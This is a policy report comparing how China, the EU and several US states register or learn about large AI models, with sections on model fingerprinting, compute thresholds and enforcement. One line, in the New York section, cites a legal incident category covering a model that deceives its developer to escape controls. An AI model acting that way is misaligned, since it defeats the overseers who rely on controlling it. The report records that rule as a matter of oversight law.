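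By June 2025, Shanghai had penalised three services for failing to meet registration requirements, according to TechNode. At the time, the city had 82 registered large models and 87 registered applications. The city may have found other unregistered services and given them time to register, so the small number of penalties doesn't necessarily mean that almost everyone had complied. In Zhejiang, officials ordered app stores to remove a face-swapping app that had not undergone a security assessment, according to The Next Web.

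In a larger case in November 2025, Shanghai's regulator told app stores to take down 54 "noncompliant" apps and penalised three websites that had refused to change their practices, according to MLex's *Shanghai tightens AI enforcement, echoing Chinese government's broader crackdown* (2025). Some or all of the apps may have been removed for reasons other than a missing filing, because "noncompliant" could refer to any of the offences in the campaign.

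Officials also remove apps for reasons other than missing registration. MLex's *China's Guangdong province pulls AI app, tightens Internet enforcement in Q2* (2025) describes an app that produced vulgar text and audio. After an on-site inspection found its content review inadequate, officials removed the app and warned its operator. The company had also failed to set up a cybersecurity management system. A count of removed AI apps would include this one even if it had been properly registered.

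Officials probably find more unregistered services than they penalize, because many providers get a chance to correct the problem first. The company in Mondaq's guide had to complete the procedure, and the guide mentions no fine. In the September statement, the regulator describes warnings, fines, removal and closure as measures against providers that refuse to correct violations. A published count of correction orders for failure to file would therefore be more useful than a count of fines.

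### Testing whether an app uses the model it names

An app can display a genuine registration number while using a different model from the one it was registered with. Suppose a company registers an app that calls Model A, which the model's supplier has filed, and then replaces Model A with its own fine-tuned copy of an unfiled open-source model. The app would normally need a national filing, but its registration number would still appear valid to an app store or a member of the public.

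Model fingerprinting identifies a model from its outputs. A tester could use it to check the company's claim without seeing the app's code:

1. The tester gets access to Model A, either through its supplier or by downloading the weights if they are open. This copy is the reference model.
2. The tester sends the same fixed prompts to the app and to the reference model. Each prompt goes to both many times, because language models usually choose their words partly at random.
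3. The tester measures how much the two sets of answers differ.
4. A statistical test estimates how often a difference this large would occur by chance if the same model had produced both sets.

For example, the tester might ask for a random number from 1 to 10. Model A answers "7" in 80 out of 100 attempts, and the app in 55. To find out whether chance could explain the gap, the tester mixes all 200 answers together, divides them randomly into two groups of 100, counts the 7s in each, and repeats this many times. Fewer than one division in 1,000 would produce a gap of 25 or more, so the app is very unlikely to be using Model A with the same settings.

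Longer answers need a measure that compares whole texts. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used one called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. In its squared form, it is:

MMD² = average similarity within the reference answers + average similarity within the app's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

One simple way to score the similarity of two texts is to count the positions at which they have the same character. If both sets come from the same model, answers should be about as similar between the sets as within them, so the result should be close to zero. For example, average similarities of 0.60 within the reference answers, 0.50 within the app's answers and 0.45 between the sets give 0.60 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.20. The tester can then use random divisions, as before, to see whether 0.20 is unusually large.

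Gao and colleagues tested their method on models altered in several ways, including fine-tuning and compression to save computing costs. With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it typically detected an alteration about three times in four. In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had released. A difference alone does not show deception, because a provider may have compressed the model or changed its settings.

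False alarms would matter in a large inspection. Suppose officials test 1,000 registered apps, 50 of which secretly use another model. A test that catches 77.4% of dishonest apps and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones would flag about 39 dishonest apps and 48 honest ones. If officials retested the flagged apps with new samples, and the errors were due only to chance, about 30 dishonest apps and two honest ones would be flagged again. Officials could reasonably use such a result to choose which companies to inspect, but it would be weak evidence for a fine.

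Many apps add hidden instructions, search results or a content filter, which can change the model's answers. An app that really does call Model A may therefore fail every comparison with the plain version of the model, however often it is retested. A test for exact equality works better for a company that passes prompts directly to a model than for a finished consumer app.

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) designed *LLMmap* to identify the model behind an app even when the app adds unknown instructions or retrieved documents. It sends specially chosen questions and uses a trained classifier to match the answers to a known model. In their experiments, it identified 42 model versions with more than 95% accuracy after as few as eight questions. A tester could first use this approach to check whether the imaginary Chinese app's answers resemble those of Model A or another known model.

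Both experiments used older models, so their error rates may not apply to current ones. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined providers that try to hide a substitution. It found that tests based only on text struggled to detect subtle changes, such as compression, and providers that sent only some requests to the substitute model. Tests that used the probabilities a model assigns to possible words were stronger, but many services don't reveal these probabilities.

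*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test meant to be harder for providers to notice. It compares each answer from a service with a set of answers from a genuine copy of the model and ranks it within that set. If the service uses the same model, its answers should be equally likely to take any rank. Too many high or low ranks suggest a different model. The queries can look like ordinary use, so a provider is less likely to recognise the test and switch back to the model it claims to use. But this method also needs a genuine copy of the model.

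Chinese officials could have an advantage in checking which model an app uses, because companies give them test accounts for a model during the filing process. These accounts would help only if they still gave access to the version the app uses. Most entries cover a whole family of models, so an app that truthfully claims to use Model A might run a newer version and fail a comparison with the one officials tested. Officials would need an up-to-date reference for each version, which the register does not currently provide.

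Fingerprinting also can't establish whether a company had to file. It might show that an app uses a fine-tuned version of a known open-source model, but not whether the company changed the model enough to need a new filing. If a company trained a new model from scratch, the test might show only that the model's answers match none of the available references. And testers must be able to reach the service, so they can't test a model that a company keeps on its own network.

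## European Union: notification of the largest models

The European Union's notification duty depends mainly on how much compute a developer used to train its model, whereas China's filing duty depends on whether a service could influence the public. Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, a company that develops one of the largest models must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, often before training has finished. The Commission must publish a list of these models but doesn't appear to have done so. The Act is unclear about models that a developer keeps for its own use.

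### The 10^25 threshold

The duty applies to a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model belongs in this category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Since capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has capabilities at that level.

A developer can estimate this figure before training. For most language models, a common approximation is 6 × the number of parameters × the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold. With half as many tokens, it would need 0.6 × 10^25, and the presumption would not apply.

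The threshold applies to a model's cumulative training compute. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run, the main stage that gives it its general abilities. Any further development by the same developer counts as part of the same model. If a company uses 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and another 0.2 × 10^25 for later improvements, the model has crossed the threshold.

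As a guide, the Commission treats a company that modifies another company's model as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For an original trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 10^25 FLOP. If the original has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that a version modified this heavily does too, and the company that modified it must send its own notification.

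This is clearer than the Chinese system, where no public rule specifies how much fine-tuning requires a new filing. But the Commission says few modifications may currently be large enough. The EU procedure therefore leaves out nearly all fine-tuned versions, including those that lost their safeguards after a little fine-tuning.

### Notification, rebuttal and designation

According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, which reproduces the text as amended in July 2026, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the requirement or the provider learns that it will.

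Providers usually know in advance that a model will cross the threshold, because large training runs need months of planning. The European Commission tells providers to estimate their compute before the main run starts. If a company decides on 1 March to begin a 100-day run on 1 May, using 2 × 10^25 FLOP at a steady rate, the model would cross the threshold around 20 June. But the company's notification is due by 15 March, because it has known since 1 March that the model would cross the threshold. If the estimate is below the threshold, the company must keep monitoring its compute in case plans change.

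A notification must state the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain how the provider calculated it. The provider submits the notification through EU SEND, a secure platform, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

The Commission learns little from these facts about what a model can do, and unlike Chinese officials, it does not receive test accounts. But the provider must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The notification mainly serves to inform the Commission that these duties apply. Providers that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice also send the Commission a report on each model.

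A provider can argue in its notification that the model, despite its size, doesn't present systemic risks, but the burden of proof is on the provider. The European Commission expects the provider to supply actual or forecast benchmark results and strongly advises it to describe the model's design, size and training data. Safeguards don't count as an argument, because the Commission believes a dangerous model still needs supervision even if it has good safeguards.

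The extra duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider, who must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. If the Commission intends to reject them, the provider can see a draft of the decision and respond before it is final.

If the Commission discovers a model that should have been notified but wasn't, it can designate the model itself and may fine the provider. The provider's duties then date back to when the model first met the condition. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Duties for such a model begin only when the Commission informs the provider, who can ask for a reassessment after six months.

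The Commission can designate a model only if it knows the model exists. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can send the Commission formal alerts. The Commission has also opened a complaints tool and a whistleblower tool, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

### Ordinary models and high-risk systems

Most general-purpose models fall below 10^25 FLOP, and their providers don't have to notify anyone. As a guide, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if training it took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech would exceed that threshold but be too narrow to count as general-purpose.

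According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of ordinary general-purpose models must instead keep technical documentation that the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, can request. They must also give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free, open-source models do not have to keep the documentation but must still publish the summary. Providers of open-source models with systemic risk must meet all of these duties.

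The EU has a separate database for high-risk AI systems, which include tools that sort job applications or score exams. A system belongs there because of its use, regardless of the compute behind it. The developer of a hiring tool might therefore have to register it even if it runs on a tiny model, while the largest chatbot model would not appear under its own name. The EU has postponed most of the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028.

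| | Ordinary general-purpose model | General-purpose model with systemic risk | High-risk AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main criterion | Broad abilities, usually above 10^23 FLOP | Capabilities of the most advanced models, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Use in a sensitive area |
| Contact with authorities | Documents on request | Notification within two weeks | Registration in a database |
| Public record | Training-content summary | Training-content summary and entry on a list | Database entry, with some exceptions |

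Adding the database entries to the notifications would not give the total number of models, because one model can support many high-risk systems or none.

### The missing public list

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets. It sets no deadline for publishing the first list.

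The Commission does not appear to have published this list. Its page on Article 52 links to the guidelines but not to a list, and neither its page on notifications nor its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* contains one. A list may still exist somewhere less obvious.

Without it, outsiders cannot check whether a particular model has been notified, whether the Commission has accepted a provider's arguments against classification, or whether the Commission has ever had to designate a model that a provider failed to report. They also cannot use capture-recapture to estimate compliance.

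The gap also causes a problem for companies that modify other developers' models. If a company cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the Commission gives it a fixed threshold instead. This is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original has systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it doesn't. A company that doesn't know which category the original belongs to therefore can't tell which threshold applies, and the two differ by a factor of 100.

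The trade-secret exception would determine how much a future list reveals. The Commission could publish every model's name and withhold only details such as its training compute. It could also omit an unreleased model entirely because its existence is a secret. Providers may have to notify the Commission of a model before they start training it, so an immediate public entry could reveal their plans to competitors. The exception is therefore most likely to matter for unreleased models, which outsiders already know least about.

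### Why an outside count would differ

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates the training compute of published models and tracks how many exceed 10^25 FLOP. There is no official figure to compare with its count, and even a complete official list probably wouldn't match it.

Epoch AI covers models from around the world, while the EU's rules generally concern those offered on its market. A developer may also release several versions based on one pre-training run, which the Commission would treat as one model but an outside researcher might count separately. Providers that placed a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so some large, well-known models can legally be missing from the list.

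Suppose a researcher finds 50 releases above the threshold. Ten aren't available in the EU, and the other 40 come from 25 pre-training runs. If five of those 25 models are still in the transition period and the Commission has accepted that two present no systemic risk, the official list would contain 18 models even with full compliance. Someone who compared 18 with 50 would wrongly conclude that almost two-thirds of the models were missing.

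The official list could also include models missing from the outside count. The Commission may learn of a model before its release, or designate one below 10^25 FLOP. Many developers don't publish their compute, so outside researchers have to estimate it and may misjudge whether a model close to the threshold exceeds it.

A change to the threshold would alter both counts. In a May 2026 version of its page on providers' obligations, the European Commission described the threshold as "currently under review", but it does not appear to have announced a result. The Commission can change the figure or add other measures, such as benchmarks, without a completely new law. Its Joint Research Centre had already published a report on compute thresholds, part of a series announced in October 2025 and meant to help decide which models might pose systemic risks (JRC, 2025).

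The category is supposed to contain the most advanced models, but as developers use more compute, the 10^25 FLOP threshold covers more models that are no longer near the frontier. Raising it would spare their providers the work of notifying and contesting the classification. However, developers need less compute over time to reach a given level of capability, which is a reason to keep the threshold where it is or lower it. If the Commission raised it to 10^26, the register could shrink sharply even if every developer still complied.

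### Models that never reach the market

How the EU's rules treat private models depends on what it means to place a model "on the market". The Act defines this as first making it available for distribution or use in the EU, as part of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The European Commission includes providing access through an API and copying a model onto a customer's own computers. A release to a few European companies can therefore count, even without a public launch, whereas Chinese lawyers disagree about whether a similar service would need a filing.

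The Commission also considers a model to be on the market if its developer uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. For example, if a company kept its largest model in-house but used it to decide which European users to ban from its chatbot, the model would probably count as on the market. It probably would not count if staff only used it to summarise their own meetings.

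The difficult cases are in between, such as when a developer uses a large unreleased model to write training material for a smaller one that it sells in Europe. If the smaller model couldn't exist without this material, the larger one looks essential to the product. But the developer might reply that it could have obtained similar material elsewhere. The guidelines don't resolve this, and the Commission says it will assess such situations case by case.

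For a model that has no such use, lawyers can read the Act in two ways.

On the narrower reading, the developer doesn't have to notify the European Commission. Article 52 puts the duty on a "provider", which the Act defines as someone who develops a model and places it on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development before market placement, except for testing in real-world conditions. Early notification would then apply only to models that a developer intends to sell or release in the EU. The Commission's FAQ supports this reading, because in it the Commission tells providers to give notice of models "to be placed on the EU market".

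The broader reading relies on Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages before the articles. It exempts a developer's own model if its use is purely internal, isn't essential to a product or service for others, and doesn't affect people's rights. But the next sentence states that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations. On this reading, the largest models remain covered even when used only internally. The FAQ also supports this reading, since it tells providers to notify the Commission "when developing" such a model. The Commission also expects providers to manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, starting with pre-training.

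The narrower reading seems legally stronger to me, because a recital can help interpret an article but can't create a duty that the articles leave out. "Always" could also mean only that once the Act applies to a model with systemic risk, the model gets no exemption, for instance for being open-source. Still, the broader reading fits the purpose of the rules better, because a model can be stolen, or cause harm during internal use, before anyone outside the company has heard of it. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question.

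The uncertainty also affects when a company must notify the Commission. If a company trains a model for internal use and decides a year later to release it in Europe, the broader reading would have required notification before training. Under the narrower reading, the company would have to notify only when it planned the release, so the Commission might learn about the model a year after the company began using it.

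### Research and military exemptions

Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A university that trains a large model only for experiments wouldn't need to notify it. A commercial laboratory could try to use the same exemption for a model that only helps its researchers, but the word "solely" makes this difficult. The exemption would no longer apply if the laboratory also used the model to answer customers' questions.

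Article 2(3) exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells a general-purpose model to both hospitals and an army must still notify the model if it exceeds the threshold. The exemption mentions systems, not models, so a lawyer could argue that a model built only for an army remains covered. But Article 2 also leaves national security to the member states, and an army that trains a model for itself isn't supplying it commercially, so such a model is unlikely to appear in any EU notification.

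Models covered by either exemption fall outside the legal scope, as do models that a developer keeps out of the EU completely. If the developer clearly forbids use in the EU but another company still builds the model into a product for the European market, the European Commission treats that company as the model's provider.

### What the first information requests show about compliance

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, dates the requests to 24 August, while an article by lawyers on Mondaq gives 29 August. The later date can't be right for the first requests. On Wednesday 26 August, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported an interview in which Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology,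 said the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, covered the requests the same day. The earlier date fits, since 24 August was the Monday of that week.

The Commission sent two sets of requests. In one, it asked some leading developers how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but said the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them.

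The other set of requests concerned copyright and went to more than 30 companies that, according to Euractiv, had either not published a summary of their training data or not answered informal questions about copyright. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Chinese companies also received requests and notes that a request doesn't prove a violation.

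An independent count suggests that missing summaries are common. AIAL, a research group in Dublin, found 39 summaries by 7 August and judged that another 20 models should have had one (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). The count left out older models whose providers have until 2027. If each summary covered one model, 39 of the 59 models (about 66%) had one. The true share could be higher because some summaries, such as Google's, cover several models, or lower because the researchers may have missed some models.

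The group found a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax. It also found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. It couldn't tell whether this broke the rules, because OpenAI may not need a separate summary if Sol is a further development of Luna. Outsiders would have the same problem with the list of notified models if it included the names of model families but not the versions each entry covered.

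The requests and the count show that some providers hadn't published a training-data summary a year after that became a duty. They don't measure compliance with the duty to notify, because all general-purpose models need a summary, including the many below 10^25 FLOP, and a company could notify the Commission of its largest model on time without publishing one. A failure to notify would be much harder for outsiders to notice than a missing summary, although the largest developers may take more care because the Commission watches them more closely.

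If a request goes unanswered, the Commission can send another and then impose a fine. It can also test a model itself, order changes or restrict the model's availability in the EU. According to Mondaq, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by November 2026 the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. It also describes an open letter in which several civil society groups warned that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute.

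The Commission would solve only part of this problem by checking the notifications it receives. If a company used 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP but calculated 0.9 × 10^25, by mistake or on purpose, it would not submit a notification. The Commission would have nothing to check and would first have to discover the training run by other means.

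## United States: from a federal reporting order to state registration of developers

In 2023 the US government ordered companies to report their largest training runs and the computing clusters that made them possible. Together, these reports would have given officials a way to notice a run that a company left out. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Congress has not replaced it. New York has since passed a law requiring the largest developers to register by 1 January 2027, but the state will list companies, not their models.

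### Executive Order 14110 and the proposed reporting rule

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on 30 October 2023, and the Federal Register published it two days later. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, developers had to tell the federal government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. These models are usually much smaller than chatbots, so the higher threshold would have missed them.

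Companies that acquired or built very powerful computing clusters had to report the hardware, the owner and any foreign involvement. The order initially set the threshold at a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second in one data centre. At full speed, a cluster of that size would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold for reporting a model. At 40% of its maximum speed, a more realistic average, it would take about 29 days.

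The order left the details to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security proposed them in September 2024 in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*. American companies and other "covered U.S. persons" would have reported every quarter and answered the bureau's follow-up questions, according to the law firm Steptoe's *BIS proposes new reporting requirements for advanced AI models and computing clusters*. Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes Reporting Requirements on the Development, Acquisition or Possession* says the reports would have described how a company was developing its models, how it protected them from theft and the results of its red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model behave dangerously.

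The rule could reach models before release, including those a company meant to keep to itself, because the duty to report depended on training. It also covered training that a company planned to start within six months. A company that decided in May to begin a large run in September would have had to include the plan in its second-quarter report, before training began and perhaps a year before it had a product to sell.

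The cluster reports would have helped officials check the training reports. If a company reported a cluster that could reach 10^26 operations in a month but no training runs for a year, officials could have asked how it was using the machines. The company might have had an innocent explanation, since the same hardware can run chatbots for customers. A company that rented its computing power would have had no cluster to report, although the order also called on cloud providers to check some of their foreign customers.

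Covered companies with nothing to report would also have had to affirm this every quarter, according to a summary of the rule in AGORA (2024), a database of AI laws and policies. These statements would have helped officials tell a company with no reportable models from one that was ignoring the rule, because a company that wanted to hide a training run would have had to lie in writing or miss a deadline that officials were watching. The requirement would have worked only for companies that officials already knew about.

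President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This removed one of the proposed rule's two main legal foundations. The other is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. AGORA's copy from November 2024 lists the rule as unfinished, and the Commerce Department does not appear to have issued a final version since.

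### Who must register in New York

New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 but complained that it lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the final version, Senate bill S 8828, on 27 March 2026. Only a "large frontier developer", defined by its training compute and revenue, has to register.

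The company must have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. That is ten times the EU's threshold, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could require notification in the EU but not registration in New York. The total includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. However, only compute that the company itself has used or intends to use counts. On the most natural reading of the text, a company that downloads an open-weights model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with another 10^23 does not become a frontier developer.

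The duty can begin before a model is finished, because the definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who has started training a model and intends to pass the threshold of 10^26 operations.

The company and its affiliates must also have had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a large group can't avoid registration by placing its laboratory in a small subsidiary. Investment doesn't count as revenue, so a start-up could spend $2 billion of its investors' money on training and remain below the limit. An investor's revenue would count only if that investor controlled the start-up.

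Finally, the Act applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York State. A company's headquarters can be elsewhere, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* points out, so a Californian company that offers its chatbot to New Yorkers should be covered. A Manhattan bank that trained a large enough general-purpose model would have to register even if only its own staff used it, whereas China's filing rules exclude internal tools.

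The Act exempts Empire AI, a research consortium in New York, and the state's accredited universities when they do academic research on AI. It also defines "person" to cover only nongovernmental bodies, which leaves out models that the armed forces or a federal agency develop themselves.

### What a company files and what the state publishes

Under section 1428, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. It files this with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services and pays a share of the office's costs. The statement must contain:

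- the company's identity and every name under which it does business
- the addresses of its main office and of each office in New York
- its main owners
- the names and details of three people whom officials can contact.

A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it or has done so in the past five years. If shares in the company or its ultimate parent trade on a stock exchange, it must list only owners of 50% or more. The company must renew the statement every two years, or earlier if the information changes materially or ownership of a frontier model passes to someone else.

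The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. The Act does not say whether the list must include addresses and owners, and it sets no date for the first edition. Still, outsiders could compare the published names with their own list of companies that appear to meet the tests and see which ones are missing, which they can't yet do in the EU.

The office can, after a hearing, impose a penalty of $1,000 a day on a developer that fails to file or to correct false information, along with any unpaid share of the office's costs. A full year of penalties would total $365,000, or about 0.07% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to register. The penalty clause refers to a "large frontier model", which the Act doesn't define. The legislature presumably meant a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer.

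New York's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one when a large developer fails to "publish or transmit" a required document. A disclosure statement seems to be such a document. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reported that the state may act against companies that fail to register, but that a spokesperson declined to explain how.

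New York's statement is much thinner than the reports that the Commerce Department proposed to collect:

| | Federal rule proposed in 2024 | New York disclosure statement |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum revenue | None | More than $500 million |
| Frequency | Every quarter | Every two years, or after certain changes |
| Information about models | Development, security and test results | None required by the Act |
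| Information about computing clusters | Yes | No |

### Registration before January 2027

Registration opened on 10 November 2026, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) and other outlets reported. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) is in charge. Companies have until 1 January 2027, the day the Act takes effect, to register, so being absent from the register before then doesn't show that a company is breaking the law.

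DIGIT is new and apparently small. Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reported that it made its first full-time hire only in September. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI laws. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that the unit was still hiring.

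Even a small office should be able to find a famous company that has not registered easily. A company that trains a large model in secret would be much harder to find, and the Act does not require data centres or cloud providers to report large training runs. An employee may be the state's best source on such a company. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) reports that James's office has encouraged employees in the AI industry to come forward as whistleblowers.

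### Models that the state cannot name

A correctly registered developer may still have models that the state doesn't know about. Suppose a company registers in January 2027 with one frontier model and trains three more over the next two years. Its name, owners and addresses stay the same, so it doesn't have to update its statement.

The state will learn about some of these models when the company deploys them, because a frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or at deployment. The report must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It may withhold details to protect trade secrets or security, but it must normally describe and justify what it withholds.

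Under the Act, to "deploy" a model is to make it available to a third party, except when the main purpose of the access is to develop or evaluate the model. The Act would therefore require a report for a limited release to ten paying customers but not for the same release to ten testers.

A large developer must send DIGIT a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal deployment, normally every three months. The Act defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. According to National Law Review, the department's current guidance gives developers 30 days after the end of each quarter to submit the summary, so the one for January to March 2027 would be due by 30 April.

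Officials could learn about a private model from these summaries, but the Act does not require a developer to name each model, give its training compute or say when staff began using it. One summary could cover all of a company's internal models. The public will not see the summaries, because the Act exempts them from the state's freedom of information law.

The New York link could leave out some internal models. For example, a company that is registered because New Yorkers use its chatbot might train another model in Texas that only its staff in California use. That model is not developed, deployed or operating in New York, so the company could reasonably argue that its quarterly summaries need not mention it.

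An accident could also bring a private model to the state's attention, though a model that works without serious trouble would never be reported this way. Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of establishing, or having good reason to believe, that it happened. They must state in the report whether it involved internal use. Most incidents in this category involve death, injury or other catastrophic harm, but they also include a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

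DIGIT may be able to ask for more without a new law. Section 1428 requires the statement to contain all the information the office demands, and section 1429 allows the office to consider further reporting requirements. The office could try to use these powers to request the name and training compute of every frontier model. Developers might object that the items listed in the Act concern only their identity, ownership and contacts, but the wording seems broad enough to me.

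### California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It has the same compute and revenue thresholds as New York's law, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The two states also have identical requirements for safety frameworks and transparency reports, as the law firm Morrison Foerster found in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A safety framework is a large developer's public account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, including those from internal use.

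In both states, large developers must also send the government confidential summaries of their assessments of internal use. In California these go to the Office of Emergency Services. Developers there have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, compared with 72 hours in New York.

Only New York adds a register to these duties. California officials receive documents from companies but have no list of the companies that should be sending them. If a developer publishes no framework and sends no summary, officials must work out from other information that the law applies to it. New York officials will have the same problem with a company that never registers, but they can easily notice when a registered company stops reporting.

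Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers describes its requirements as similar to California's, plus independent audits of safety compliance. Neither The Paypers nor Infobae mentions a register in Illinois, but the audits could help reveal private models. If a developer's framework covers internal use, an auditor checking compliance with it would need to know which models the developer's staff use. Whether the state would learn the names of those models would depend on what the auditor had to report.

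### A company below the revenue test

A hypothetical start-up has $200 million in revenue in 2026 and no affiliates. In March 2027 it begins a training run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations in a New York data centre. Training ends in June, and only its staff use the model until November, when the company starts selling access to it.

Under the proposed federal rule, the company would have had to report the run before it began, because the rule applied regardless of revenue. Further reports could have covered the model's test results and security while it was still private.

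In New York, the start-up becomes a frontier developer in March but not a large one, so it does not have to register, publish a safety framework or send summaries about internal use. From March to November, the only thing it must report to the state about the model is any critical safety incident. In November it must publish a basic transparency report on its own website. If it doesn't, the Attorney General can't impose the Act's penalties of $1 million and $3 million, which apply only to large frontier developers.

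California's law leads to almost the same result. The start-up must publish a basic transparency report when it begins selling access and must report critical safety incidents, but it does not have to produce a framework or summaries about internal use. If Illinois applies the same revenue test to its additional duties, the start-up would also be exempt from the audit.

Suppose the model sells well and the company's revenue reaches $600 million in 2027. On 1 January 2028, it becomes a large frontier developer and must register in New York, ten months after it began training. If it had kept the model private and relied on investors' money, it might never have had to register. Under the EU's rules, if the company planned to sell the model in Europe, it would have had to submit a notification before training began, regardless of its revenue.

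The revenue test spares small companies paperwork, which makes sense for duties such as writing a detailed framework but less sense for a register. A company that can pay for 10^26 operations can easily send the state its name and address, and its model could be as dangerous as one from a company with more revenue.

### The White House accord and federal pre-emption

The federal government changed its approach to identifying advanced models in 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order calls for a classified benchmarking process to decide which systems are "covered frontier models", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The decision depends on a model's cyber capabilities, so a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations could qualify. Because the process is classified, outsiders may be unable to find out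 which models officials have examined.

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. An auditor might learn about a company's private models, but none of these commitments requires the companies to tell the government which models exist. The accord is not legally enforceable and applies only to the companies that signed it.

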